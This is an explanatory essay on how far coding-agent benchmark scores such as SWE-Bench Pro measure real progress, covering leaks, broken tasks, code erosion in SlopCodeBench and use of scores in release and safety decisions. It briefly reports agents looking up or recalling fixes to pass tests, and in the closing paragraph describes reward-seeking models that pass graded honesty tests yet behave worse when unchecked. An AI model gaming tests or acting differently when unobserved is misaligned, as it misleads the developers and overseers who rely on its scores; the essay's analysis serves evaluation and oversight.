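In eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 57 points. Choosing the luckiest of many versions could plausibly account for several of those points. Other causes could be larger:

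- GPT-5 was already available when the benchmark came out, and Deng and colleagues list it at 41.8%. If that had been the starting point, the rise would have been 38.5 points, so differences in how people ran the models may explain as much as a third of it.
- Closing the leaks that let agents look up the fix lowered one model's score by 14 points.
- Agents must have passed dozens of tasks that OpenAI considers broken, some of them perhaps by recalling the original solution.

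These effects overlap and come from different models, so subtracting them from the 57 points would not measure the real progress. But the progress was clearly large. With no internet connection except to the model, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired version. It also solved 74% of Datacurve's newly written DeepSWE tasks. Repeated use of the benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise.

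Running the same 2025 and 2026 models on both the public set and Scale AI's private counterpart, in one harness and with the leaks closed, could give a more direct answer. If the newer model led by 50 points on the public tasks and by 43 on the private ones, about 7 points of the public lead would probably come from exposure to the public tasks or from choices based on them. A company can do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping one benchmark out of all development decisions and recording every run.

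### From passing tests to useful work

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes its tests. FrontierCode 2.0 includes maintainers' criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, far below the near-perfect scores on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The two benchmarks also have different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how many passing patches a maintainer would reject.

An agent can pass more tests after training without producing more useful patches. Suppose it passes 60 of 100 tasks before training, and maintainers would merge 60% of the passing patches. After training it passes 70, but maintainers would merge only half of those patches. The number of patches worth merging has fallen from 36 to 35. To check for this, a developer would give maintainers passing patches from both versions of the agent to review, mixed with patches by human contributors, without saying who wrote which.

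Benchmarks that end after one patch also miss what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but no memory of the earlier conversation and no tests. In one problem, it first writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, patterns based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rewrite a lot of code.

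The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. It passed all the core tests, which cover only behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8%. The first figure is much lower partly because it includes all the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. No model passed every test in a whole problem.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how tangled the code became. They gave each function $f$ a weight of

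$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where $CC$ counts the independent paths through the function. What they call erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Asking the agents for cleaner code gave them a better start but did not slow the decline.

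The tests alone would not have revealed this decline. But both measures capture only indirectly how hard code is to maintain, and the study did not have maintainers work with the code. The models are also older than today's leading models, which may write cleaner code.

### Release and safety decisions

Developers and buyers base decisions on these scores. OpenAI uses evaluation results when making deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model, and gives the example of an engineering director who sees 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director would learn more from a trial on the company's own recent bugs, with its engineers reviewing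 the patches.

For a release decision, the main danger is a score that is too high. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail covering the tasks reviewers removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, what the developer did about leaks, and the score on any cleaner subset. Companies should do the same for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test, Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about how it built or checked that test.

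For a safety decision, a score that is too low can be worse than one that is too high. If a company plans to add safeguards only when a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, broken tasks, an unfamiliar harness or a short time limit could keep a capable model's score below the company's threshold. Pass@1 can also understate the danger, because an attacker can try many times and can often see when an attack has worked. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore requires many attempts per task, a harness that suits the model, and a check that the failed tasks are solvable. Training that only makes an existing ability more reliable can still raise the risk.

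How much freedom to give an agent depends on how it behaves when nobody is grading it, and coding scores are weak evidence of that. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may also do well on tests of honesty and obedience, since those have graders too. Before giving an agent access to live systems, a company needs evidence from situations where the agent has no reason to expect a check, and controls that still work if the agent behaves worse on those systems than it did in testing.
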